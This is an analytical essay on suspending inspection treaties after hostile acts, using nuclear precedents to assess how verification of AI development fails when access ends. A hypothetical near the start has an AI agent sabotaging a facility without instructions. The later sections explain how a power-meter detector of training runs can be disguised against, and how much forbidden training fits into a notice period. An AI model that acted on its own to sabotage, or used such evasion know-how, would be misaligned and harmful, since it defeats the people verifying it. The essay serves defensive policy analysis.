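Averland's case for suspending the treaty is strongest if Brennia's intelligence service carried out the attack. The rule that inspection data must stay secret is probably essential to the treaty, because states would not admit inspectors without it. Averland could suspend the treaty with Brennia under Article 60, but only after following the notice procedure. It would have to rely on special urgency or an urgent countermeasure to bar Brennia's inspectors that week.

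Averland would still have to accept inspections under its obligations to the eight other parties. It could argue that the attack had radically changed the position of every state that admits inspectors, which would let it suspend the whole treaty for itself. The others might reply that the treaty works well enough once Brennia's staff are excluded. Averland could avoid that dispute by withdrawing under the exit clause, but it would then lose its right to inspect the other parties.

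If Brennia hired criminals instead of using its own officers, Averland would have to show that Brennia instructed, directed or controlled them. The ICJ requires "effective control" over the operation itself, so evidence that Brennia paid or equipped the group might not be enough.

If a state outside the treaty carried out the attack, Averland could take countermeasures against that state, such as withholding something it owes that state under another agreement. But it could not justify shutting out the treaty's inspectors as a countermeasure, because it owes inspections to the nine other parties, none of which attacked it.

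The answer changes if Brennia gave the attacker the plan. Brennia would then have broken its duty of confidentiality, and Averland could respond to that breach even though Brennia had no part in the sabotage. If one of Brennia's inspectors sold the plan for private gain, Brennia could argue that it was not responsible for his crime. Averland would reply that Brennia had failed to protect the data, which might be easier to prove than an order to leak it. If the inspectors worked for an international organisation instead of Brennia, a leak by one of them might not be a breach by any party to the treaty.

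If the attacker is unknown, suspicion will not be enough. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was behind a missile strike and a mine explosion that damaged two ships. Averland would find it just as hard to justify accusing Brennia merely because Brennia's inspectors had drawn the plan, since the saboteurs could have stolen it from either state's computers.

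Averland can still use the exit clause while it investigates. If it gives notice on 4 May, it must continue to admit inspectors until 4 August, unless the other parties agree to a pause or it can plead necessity. It could revoke the notice in July if investigators trace the leak and the parties fix it. It could also ask the other parties to agree to suspend inspections at the damaged site alone, which they can do without deciding who was to blame.

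An AI agent might also have carried out the sabotage without anyone's instructions. If a private company in Brennia ran the agent, the agent's conduct would not automatically count as Brennia's. But states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights, as the ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* (1949). If Brennia had known about the agent and failed to act, Averland could consider countermeasures for that failure, but it could rely on Article 60 only if Brennia had also broken the inspection treaty.

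## How states have left inspection and reporting arrangements after hostile acts

States that break off inspections after a hostile act usually suspend them and remain in the treaty. Iran, Russia, North Korea and China stopped nuclear inspections, arms-control duties or official talks at least ten times between 1993 and 2025. Only North Korea announced that it was leaving a treaty, and many governments deny that its withdrawal was valid. An attack was rarely the only reason, because the state usually had an older dispute with the inspectors or another government.

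### Iran from 2020 to 2022

On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel. Within a week its parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to higher levels. It also ordered the government to end the extra inspections Iran had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, unless Iran obtained sanctions relief within about two months. The killing probably made the law easier to pass, but members had been working on the bill beforehand, and Iran's complaint about sanctions went back to May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal.

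The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had basic rights in Iran under a binding safeguards agreement, in force since 1974 and required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It had extra rights under the 2015 nuclear deal and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and was applying it only provisionally. Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021 without using any exit clause.

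On the same day, Iran stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires it to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. This step was legally more doubtful because the rule is part of the arrangements under the safeguards agreement, and Iran can change those arrangements only with the agency's consent, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

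At first the inspectors lost access to some places, but cameras kept running in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran held the recordings. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked one of these workshops, at Karaj, and destroyed a camera. Iran removed the others and suggested that the attackers might have used them, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called absurd. Iran did not agree to replacements until December. According to Crisis Group, while Iran was withholding access to the equipment, Grossi told the agency's Board of Governors that confidence in the monitoring record was declining.

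In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the nuclear deal had provided for. No attack prompted the removal, which came just after the IAEA's 35-state Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency lost its "continuity of knowledge" (an unbroken record of where items are and what has been done with them) for centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to restore that record.

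The other parties to the deal responded mainly by trying to revive it, and failed. Iran has not applied the Additional Protocol since. But its basic safeguards agreement continued to operate, so inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants regularly in June 2025.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The day before the attacks began, the IAEA Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over uranium traces. Al-Monitor (2026) points out that this dispute predated the war.

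The IAEA halted its visits when the bombing began, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, which gave Iran control over when inspections could resume.

Iran claimed to suspend an agreement that, in the IAEA's view, no party can suspend "under any circumstances". It did not give notice of withdrawal under the NPT. Iran International quotes Grossi as saying that the law might create duties inside Iran but not for the agency. In February 2026 Iran answered that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This argument resembles the pleas of impossibility and necessity, which would at best excuse Iran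 temporarily.

The most serious loss concerned uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA last verified Iran's uranium stocks as a whole on 17 May 2025, when Iran had 408.6 kg of this material. Inspectors kept working until 12 June, and the agency estimates that the stock had reached 440.9 kg on 13 June. It had verified 432.9 kg of that amount, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 it had not seen this material for almost 18 months.

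A year after the attacks, the IAEA also still did not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants was. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it was setting up the plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to examine it the next day, but the attacks began that day and the agency cancelled the visit. It has relied on commercial satellite pictures, which in early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to go in and check, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack.

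Inspectors regained some access within three months. They visited the Bushehr power plant in late August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would restart. The agency would give notice of visits to undamaged sites as before, while Iran would first send a report on the bombed sites and the material in them. By 11 November, Iran had counted 11 inspections since the end of August. None was at a bombed site, and Iran had not sent the report.

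The Cairo agreement collapsed for diplomatic reasons. Britain, France and Germany had restored UN sanctions on Iran in late September. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reports that on 20 November the Board passed a resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, demanding information about the uranium and the bombed sites. Iran terminated the agreement the same day. Russia had voted against the resolution, and its IAEA delegation argued in *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that nothing in Grossi's report warranted one. The sponsors replied that they were asking only for information Iran was already obliged to provide. Both claims can be true, but the resolution gave Iran an occasion to end an arrangement that had been producing some inspections.

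By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged site at least once except a power plant at Karun, according to PBS. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its work a second time. It returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum setting out principles for ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The only inspection that followed was another visit to Bushehr in September.

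The Board's response became harsher. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but it had delayed since June 2025 to give Iran time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). In November, Grossi asked only for "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

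Iran's position had also hardened. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Grossi had told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited resolutions that call such attacks violations of international law. Iran evidently wanted him to condemn the attackers as well.

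Iran was still a party to the NPT in October 2026, although its parliament was preparing to consider withdrawal (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). In September, 130 members had called for Iran to leave, arguing that accepting inspections had brought no security and had only helped enemies identify targets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). They offered no proof that inspection data had guided the bombs. But people whose facilities were open to inspectors and then attacked need little proof to accept the argument, and a government whose data centre had been bombed could use it too.

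### Russia and New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed missiles and bombers.

Russia had already stopped allowing inspections under the New START treaty before the attacks it later complained about. The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia used a clause allowing temporary exemptions to exempt all its sites, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in America. In December, Ukrainian drones struck two Russian bases for strategic bombers, at Engels and near Ryazan. On 21 February 2023, President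 Putin cited these attacks when he announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He alleged that NATO specialists had helped to prepare the drones and asked how the West could then expect to inspect the bases. He also complained about American aims in Ukraine and about the nuclear forces of Britain and France, which the treaty did not cover.

Article XIV of New START allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but did not provide for suspension. Russia could have left lawfully by June 2023. Instead, it suspended the treaty and promised to keep to the warhead limits until the treaty expired. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of not complying. The US State Department called the suspension legally invalid. Ukraine was not a party to the treaty, so Russia would have had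 to show that the United States was responsible for the drone attacks before treating them as an American breach.

American inspectors lost little physical access in February 2023, because they had not been to a Russian base for almost three years. The loss of data and notifications mattered more. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications since 2011. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but it could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The State Department told Congress in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but that it did not believe Russia had gone far above it.

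The United States responded with countermeasures. In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data. In June it stopped sending most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and ended the exchange of missile test data. It told Russia about each step in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. Both governments continued to warn each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

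Inspections never resumed. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The parties had already used the single five-year extension the treaty allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had ended verification three years earlier while remaining a party, so it never had to decide whether to withdraw.

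### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea tried to leave the NPT in 1993, although it had not come under physical attack. Early that year the IAEA found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match inspectors' samples, and demanded access to two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. The United States and South Korea were about to resume a large annual military exercise. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, describing the exercise as a rehearsal for nuclear war and accusing the agency of serving the United States.

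Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke states, so the withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. The Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks with it in New York. On 11 June, North Korea suspended the withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

Inspectors regained some access after more than a year of further conflict. In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made earlier. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and its plant for extracting plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors then monitored the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years, although North Korea never gave them the full access that its safeguards agreement required.

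That agreement broke down in late 2002. The United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. The IAEA Board adopted a resolution on 6 January 2003 demanding their return. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT with almost immediate effect, citing the resolution and American hostility.

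North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and needed to serve only the last day. Critics answer that Article X does not let a state pause its notice and resume it ten years later. They say that halting the withdrawal in 1993 cancelled the notice, as Finke implies by calling the withdrawal "reversed", and that North Korea had to give new notice with up-to-date reasons. Some lawyers reply that even if new notice was required, the January 2003 announcement would itself have served as notice and taken effect that April. Others add that a state already in breach of the treaty should not be able to escape its duties by leaving.

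The other parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. At their first meeting after it announced its withdrawal, the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself so that nobody had to rule on the question. The United States continues to accuse North Korea of violating the treaty. The dispute has made little practical difference, since neither legal view has brought inspectors back.

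When the inspectors left, they could no longer monitor about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not adopt a resolution until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. IAEA staff returned in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown at Yongbyon. North Korea expelled them in April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and they have not returned.

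### China's suspended talks

China's suspensions are the closest precedent for the planned US–China channel on AI incidents, even though they involved no inspectors and no binding treaty on access. Like the arrangements China suspended, the channel depends on both governments choosing to talk.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three kinds of military contact: calls between regional commanders, yearly talks on defence policy, and meetings about safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. It presented all eight steps as countermeasures to the visit, though most were only retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful.

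In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States had lost one way of asking China questions in a crisis. The American government protested but did not cancel other contacts in return, and kept asking for the military talks to restart.

China restored the channels in stages. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2022 to resume climate talks, and a year later to resume military contacts and cooperation on drugs. The three military contacts that China had "cancelled" all resumed in 2024, although that word suggested a permanent end. The defence policy talks took place in January, the maritime meetings in April and the commanders' call in September, 25 months after China had cancelled it.

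China and the United States held separate arms-control talks in November 2023, their first in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China suspended discussion of a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and that round does not appear to have taken place before Biden left office in January 2025. But China continued to cooperate on arms control when it wanted to. It told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test in September 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command.

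### How often states suspended, and what prompted them

| Step | What came shortly before | What the state did | Whether access or talks returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, March 1993 | Board's demand to see two sites; military exercise | Gave notice of withdrawal, then halted it | Partly, from 1994 to 2002 |
| North Korea, January 2003 | Loss of fuel deliveries; Board resolution | Announced withdrawal | Partly, from 2007 to 2009 |
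| Iran, February 2021 | Killing of a scientist; US sanctions | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol | No |
| Iran, June 2022 | Board resolution | Removed monitoring equipment | Not in full |
| Iran, July 2025 | Strikes; Board finding of non-compliance | Suspended cooperation by law | At undamaged sites only |
| Iran, November 2025 | Board resolution | Terminated the Cairo agreement | No replacement by early December 2026 |
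| Russia, August 2022 | Sanctions and travel restrictions | Exempted all its sites from inspection | No |
| Russia, February 2023 | Drone attacks; war in Ukraine | Suspended its participation | No |
| China, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact | Military talks by September 2024 |
| China, July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Suspended arms-control talks | Not by January 2025 |

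North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 and Iran's termination of the Cairo agreement are the only steps in the table that a state presented as a final exit from an agreement and did not later reverse. The Cairo agreement only set out working procedures, and Iran's duties under the safeguards agreement remained. Suspension appeals to states because they keep their seat, their legal claims and the chance to trade inspections for something they want. It can leave inspectors with as little access as withdrawal does. Neither Russia, which suspended, nor North Korea, which withdrew, has inspectors from the relevant arrangement on its territory today.

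Only three of the ten steps came shortly after a killing or a physical attack. The strikes of June 2025 are the most likely of the three to have been a cause, since they stopped inspections on the first day and damaged the sites that inspectors would have visited. The killing in 2020 sped up a bill that already existed. Russia had closed its bases to inspectors four months before the drone attacks on them, so the attacks cannot explain the closure and were at most one reason for the later suspension.

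Criticism from the inspecting body was a more common trigger. Five of the six steps by Iran and North Korea came soon after the IAEA Board passed a resolution against the state concerned. This suggests that an inspected party may be most likely to leave just after an unfavourable finding, when it can also cite a hostile act as its reason. The resolutions were responses to earlier obstruction, so the pattern does not show that the Board should not have passed them.

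The table contains only states that reduced their cooperation, so it cannot show how often attacked states do so. Iraq stayed in the NPT and kept accepting routine inspections after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, but it also started a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Ukraine asked the IAEA for more help after Russia's invasion in 2022, and the agency has since kept staff at all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants. Ukraine wanted witnesses to Russia's actions, and a developer under attack might want outside evaluators for the same reason, particularly if it needed to show that it had not caused the damage itself.

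### Where the likeness to AI fails

AI arrangements should in one respect be easier to restore than nuclear ones, because private developers face pressure from governments and businesses. The European Commission can already fine a developer that refuses it access, whereas no court or ministry can order Iran to readmit inspectors. A developer's customers, investors and insurers may also want the tests to continue. But withdrawal from AI arrangements is harder to detect. Outsiders knew quickly that nuclear inspectors had lost access because Iran passed a law, Putin gave a speech, and the IAEA reports on Iran every three months, but they might never learn that a developer had shut out an evaluator.

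Uranium is also easier than model weights to account for after a gap in inspections. If Iran readmitted inspectors, they could weigh the uranium they found and compare it with the 440.9 kg estimated for June 2025 to see whether a large amount was missing, although bomb damage would complicate the comparison. A developer can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so even if returning evaluators confirmed that the original was still on the server, they would not know whether anyone had copied it.

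AI capabilities also change much faster than nuclear arsenals. American officials could still estimate Russia's deployed warheads fairly well almost five years after their last inspection, because missiles and submarines take years to build and satellites can see many of them. Developers release new frontier models every few months. If an evaluator lost access for 25 months, which is how long American and Chinese commanders went without a call, it would return to models developed while it was away.

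## What outsiders stop knowing when verification ends

When a developer or state ends verification, outsiders stop learning which models it is training and how well its safeguards work. Evaluators also lose a point of comparison for the developers that remain. If access returns, evaluators can recount the chips and test the current models, but they usually cannot reconstruct what happened during the gap unless the developer or state kept records that it could not have altered unnoticed.

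### How inspectors know what happened between visits

Nuclear inspectors start from a baseline, a checked account of what a country has and where. They cannot watch every storeroom constantly, so they use seals, cameras and electronic logs to maintain continuity of knowledge between visits. Suppose they weigh 40 drums of uranium, put them in a room and seal the door. If the seal is intact three months later and the camera recorded nobody going in, they do not need to weigh the drums again.

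According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors must examine the container and the fastening as well as the seal, because a thief could cut through the container wall and leave the seal untouched. A broken seal does not prove that anyone removed material, so inspectors measure the material again to find out.

Inspectors can re-measure drums they have already counted, but this method cannot account for machines that a factory made while nobody was watching, because inspectors do not know how many there should be. The IAEA draws a similar distinction in Iran. It calls its lost knowledge of the uranium stocks an urgent problem, but says the centrifuge record cannot be restored.

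*Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) cites an estimate by Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programmes. If Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025, more than 1,300 advanced machines would be unaccounted for, enough for a small secret plant.

Finding those machines would take more than letting inspectors back in. Iran would first have to declare what it had made, and inspectors would then have to count and tag individual centrifuge parts and the equipment that makes them. Schiff doubts that even a fully cooperative government could give a complete account, because the strikes probably destroyed records, several leading scientists are dead, and Iran probably let only a few specialists see the whole programme. She still wants a declaration, since inspectors could compare even an imperfect one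 with what they find.

Inspectors can quickly lose continuity of knowledge. When Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in June 2022, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had three or four weeks before they would lose it, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. Crisis Group writes that he also warned the Board that a new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be less certain the longer the gap lasted. The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reports that some gaps had by then lasted too long for inspectors to fill completely.

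### The equivalent records for AI

An AI developer also has things that outsiders can recount and a history that they can't.

| Record | What it establishes | Whether outsiders can rebuild it after a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many AI chips the party has, and where | Mostly, by recounting and checking sales records, though hidden sites may stay hidden |
| Records of training runs | What the chips computed, and for how long | Only if the party kept its logs and intermediate copies of the model |
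| Model versions | Which model an evaluator tested, and which is in use | Only if the party kept each version and can prove that it is the original |
| Incident log | What went wrong, and when | Partly, from stored transcripts and from victims who noticed |

The chip inventory is the easiest to restore, because inspectors can check a sample. The IAEA's glossary gives the sample size as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number of missing items that would matter, and β is the accepted chance that the sample includes none of the missing items. If a site should hold 10,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing that 250 are gone, they need to check only 92 at random (10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/250)) ≈ 91.7), provided they have the old list of serial numbers and can recognise a dummy.

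But a full set of chips does not reveal what those chips computed while the inspectors were away.

Incident logs depend on what the developer has kept. Anthropic found its fourth break-in months later because it had kept the transcripts. Outsiders could not have relied on the victims, some of whom noticed nothing. A developer that routinely deleted transcripts after 30 days would lose this history even if it did not mean to hide anything.

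### How much training fits into a notice period

The amount of computing in a training run is:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could reach that limit in about 2.9 days. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips achieve 40% of this on useful work, and all of them work on the same run without long interruptions, together they perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day.

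The table compares three cluster sizes over two notice periods: the four months Finke recommends for an AI treaty, and the twelve-month minimum for leaving a treaty with no exit clause.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Operations in 4 months (120 days) | Operations in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | 6.6 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 250 | About 117 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
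| 10,000 | About 2.9 days | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The draft treaty would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A group at that limit would need about five years to complete a banned training run, while a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than a week. If the state gave four months' notice and shut out inspectors the same day, it could complete 41 such runs before its withdrawal took effect. It could instead use those four months for a single run with about ten times the 4 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In twelve months it could pass 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's law.

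A longer notice period therefore protects the other parties only if inspections continue until it ends. If the inspectors have already left, the state might already be doing what the agreement prohibits, and the extra months only delay the date on which that becomes legal.

These training times depend heavily on the assumptions. With 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed, and the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, every run takes about 40% of the time in the table. The group with 16 chips would then need two years instead of five. Slow connections between scattered chips would lengthen the run. The times also don't show how capable the model would be, since better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable each year.

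Inspectors who return after a gap can use the same formula in reverse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator shows what its chips were doing and inspectors check whether the unexplained computing is enough for a forbidden run. After a gap of 120 days, the operator of 10,000 chips would have to account for almost 98% of the 4.1 × 10^25 possible operations, because a run of 10^24 operations needs only 2.4% of them.

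That precision is hard to achieve. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator honestly declares as 10^25 operations may have used 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times the size of the run the inspectors are trying to rule out. They can reduce this uncertainty by re-running parts of the declared work, but only if the operator kept the data and the intermediate copies of the model.

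### Why evaluation results go out of date

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools. More training can give the next version new abilities, and a change to the safeguards can create or fix a weakness. A developer can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

If a model could plan a cyberattack in March, its successor probably can too, unless the developer deliberately removed the ability. But a successor might also be able to plan one even if the earlier model could not. Reassuring findings about capabilities therefore go out of date sooner than worrying ones, and governments are most likely to rely on the reassuring ones when they allow a model to be sold. With safeguards, worrying findings can also go out of date quickly, because developers often repair a weakness soon after learning of it.

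A developer can have a new model version within an ordinary notice period. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was on the market in June 2026, and by September the company had Mythos 5.1. An evaluator that lost access in July would have had no results for Mythos 5.1.

Progress is also speeding up, at least at Anthropic. If METR is right that the company's pace has roughly doubled in a year, outsiders now miss as much progress in a four-month gap as they would have missed in eight months in 2025. Across METR's plausible range, the equivalent is five to twelve months.

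Long gaps in verification could also hide a change in the order of the leading countries. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American evaluators could not test China's unreleased models for seven months, a Chinese developer could catch up without their knowing, as long as it kept its best model private.

### What outsiders can still find out

Outsiders can find large data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite surveillance is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might fail below that. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. A cluster of 250 chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations within a four-month notice period. At the same power per chip, it would draw only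 about a quarter of a megawatt and could sit in an ordinary building.

A picture of a known site can show that its owner is expanding it, but not what the chips inside are computing. The IAEA had the same difficulty in Iran, where it could see activity at the bombed enrichment plants but could not confirm "the nature and the purpose" of it without access, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

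Power readings can reveal more about what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving a model to customers doesn't produce this regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a site's supply cable and wrote software to follow the rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time.

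They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held at larger scale, the 10,000 chips would need 5.6 to 10.7 days of disguised training to match an undisguised run of 10^24 operations. That is still a small part of any notice period, so a verifier would have to act on an alarm within days.

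All of this evidence comes from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so a monthly electricity bill would show only how much energy the site used. After a withdrawal, the method's usefulness depends on who controls the electricity supply. If a developer left its testing agreement, its own government might get readings from the electricity company without the developer's help. A foreign government could not easily do the same after a state left a treaty, because that state could remove the meter.

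Chip-sale records come from manufacturers and dealers, so outsiders can collect them without the buyer's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but could identify the sites of only 15%. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A cluster of 10,000 chips is about 0.05% of the world total.

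These records are most useful when inspectors have a good inventory from before the withdrawal. They can then add later purchases to the chips they last counted and estimate the most computing the departed party could have done. Governments that remain in an agreement may also be able to stop further sales, because only a few companies make the essential parts. Neither step reveals how the party is using the chips it already has.

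An insider can explain what a run is for, whether managers switched off a safeguard and who ordered it, none of which a satellite or power meter can reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes could still work if a developer split its training among many small clusters. But inspectors cannot control when a whistleblower comes forward, and if nobody does, the reason may be that nothing is wrong, that staff are afraid, or that the few people who know about a project support it.

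Evaluators can also test any model that the departed developer releases to the public. If the developer publishes the weights, evaluators can run the model on their own computers without its safeguards, and the developer cannot cut them off. If the developer only sells access through its own servers, it can close their accounts, and they can only test the model with its safeguards in place. A refusal to help with a weapon would then not show whether the model was capable of helping. Either way, evaluators would learn nothing about a model that the developer used only internally, and they could not start testing a released model before its release day.

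### Records that outsiders can check later

A developer that no longer wants to give outsiders access could still preserve evidence for them by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a file such as a model's weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a secure commitment is "hiding", meaning that nobody can work out the file from the string, and "binding", meaning that the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches. An auditor can therefore detect if a developer passes an audit with one model and then presents another as the same one.

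Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, suspends its testing arrangement in March after a leak and, fearing another, refuses to hand over any models or data. But every day until September it publishes cryptographic commitments to the current state of its training runs, the data used and its logs. When evaluators return, they choose 60 intervals at random and ask Larkfield to open the files so that they can repeat the calculations. If Larkfield had falsified 5% of the intervals, the evaluators would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). They could therefore check much of what happened during the suspension after it ended.

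Several research groups have designed parts of such a system:

- *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a running record of every training step, with a commitment to the weights that lets later verifiers link any saved copy of the model to the record.
- *OVIG* (2026) has the developer post its commitments on a blockchain before a committee randomly chooses which intervals to check. The developer cannot prepare only the intervals that the committee will examine.
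- *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of a platform that runs a training job and issues a signed list of its ingredients. A verifier can later check the signatures and compare the files with the list.

All of these depend on the departed party at the time of checking. OVIG's design assumes that the developer keeps the underlying evidence available, and it does not protect the privacy of data during a dispute. If a developer deleted its files, outsiders would be left with strings they could not open. They would know it had failed to produce the evidence, but not what the evidence contained. Without the developer's help, they could use a simple commitment only if they got the file some other way. For example, if someone published stolen weights, outsiders could check whether the weights matched the model Larkfield had declared.

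*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that slightly changing the wording of a training text produces a completely different string, even if the meaning stays the same. Evaluators could therefore use the strings to confirm that Larkfield had kept its original files, but could not easily use them to search for a particular book if they had a different edition.

Larkfield could also carry out a run in secret. Commitments make it difficult to falsify a declared run, but outsiders still need chip counts, power readings or compute accounting to find an undeclared one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed design in which special hardware would track the chips' operations closely enough to prove that certain work did not take place. The parties would have to install it before any of them withdrew.

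### Losing a point of comparison

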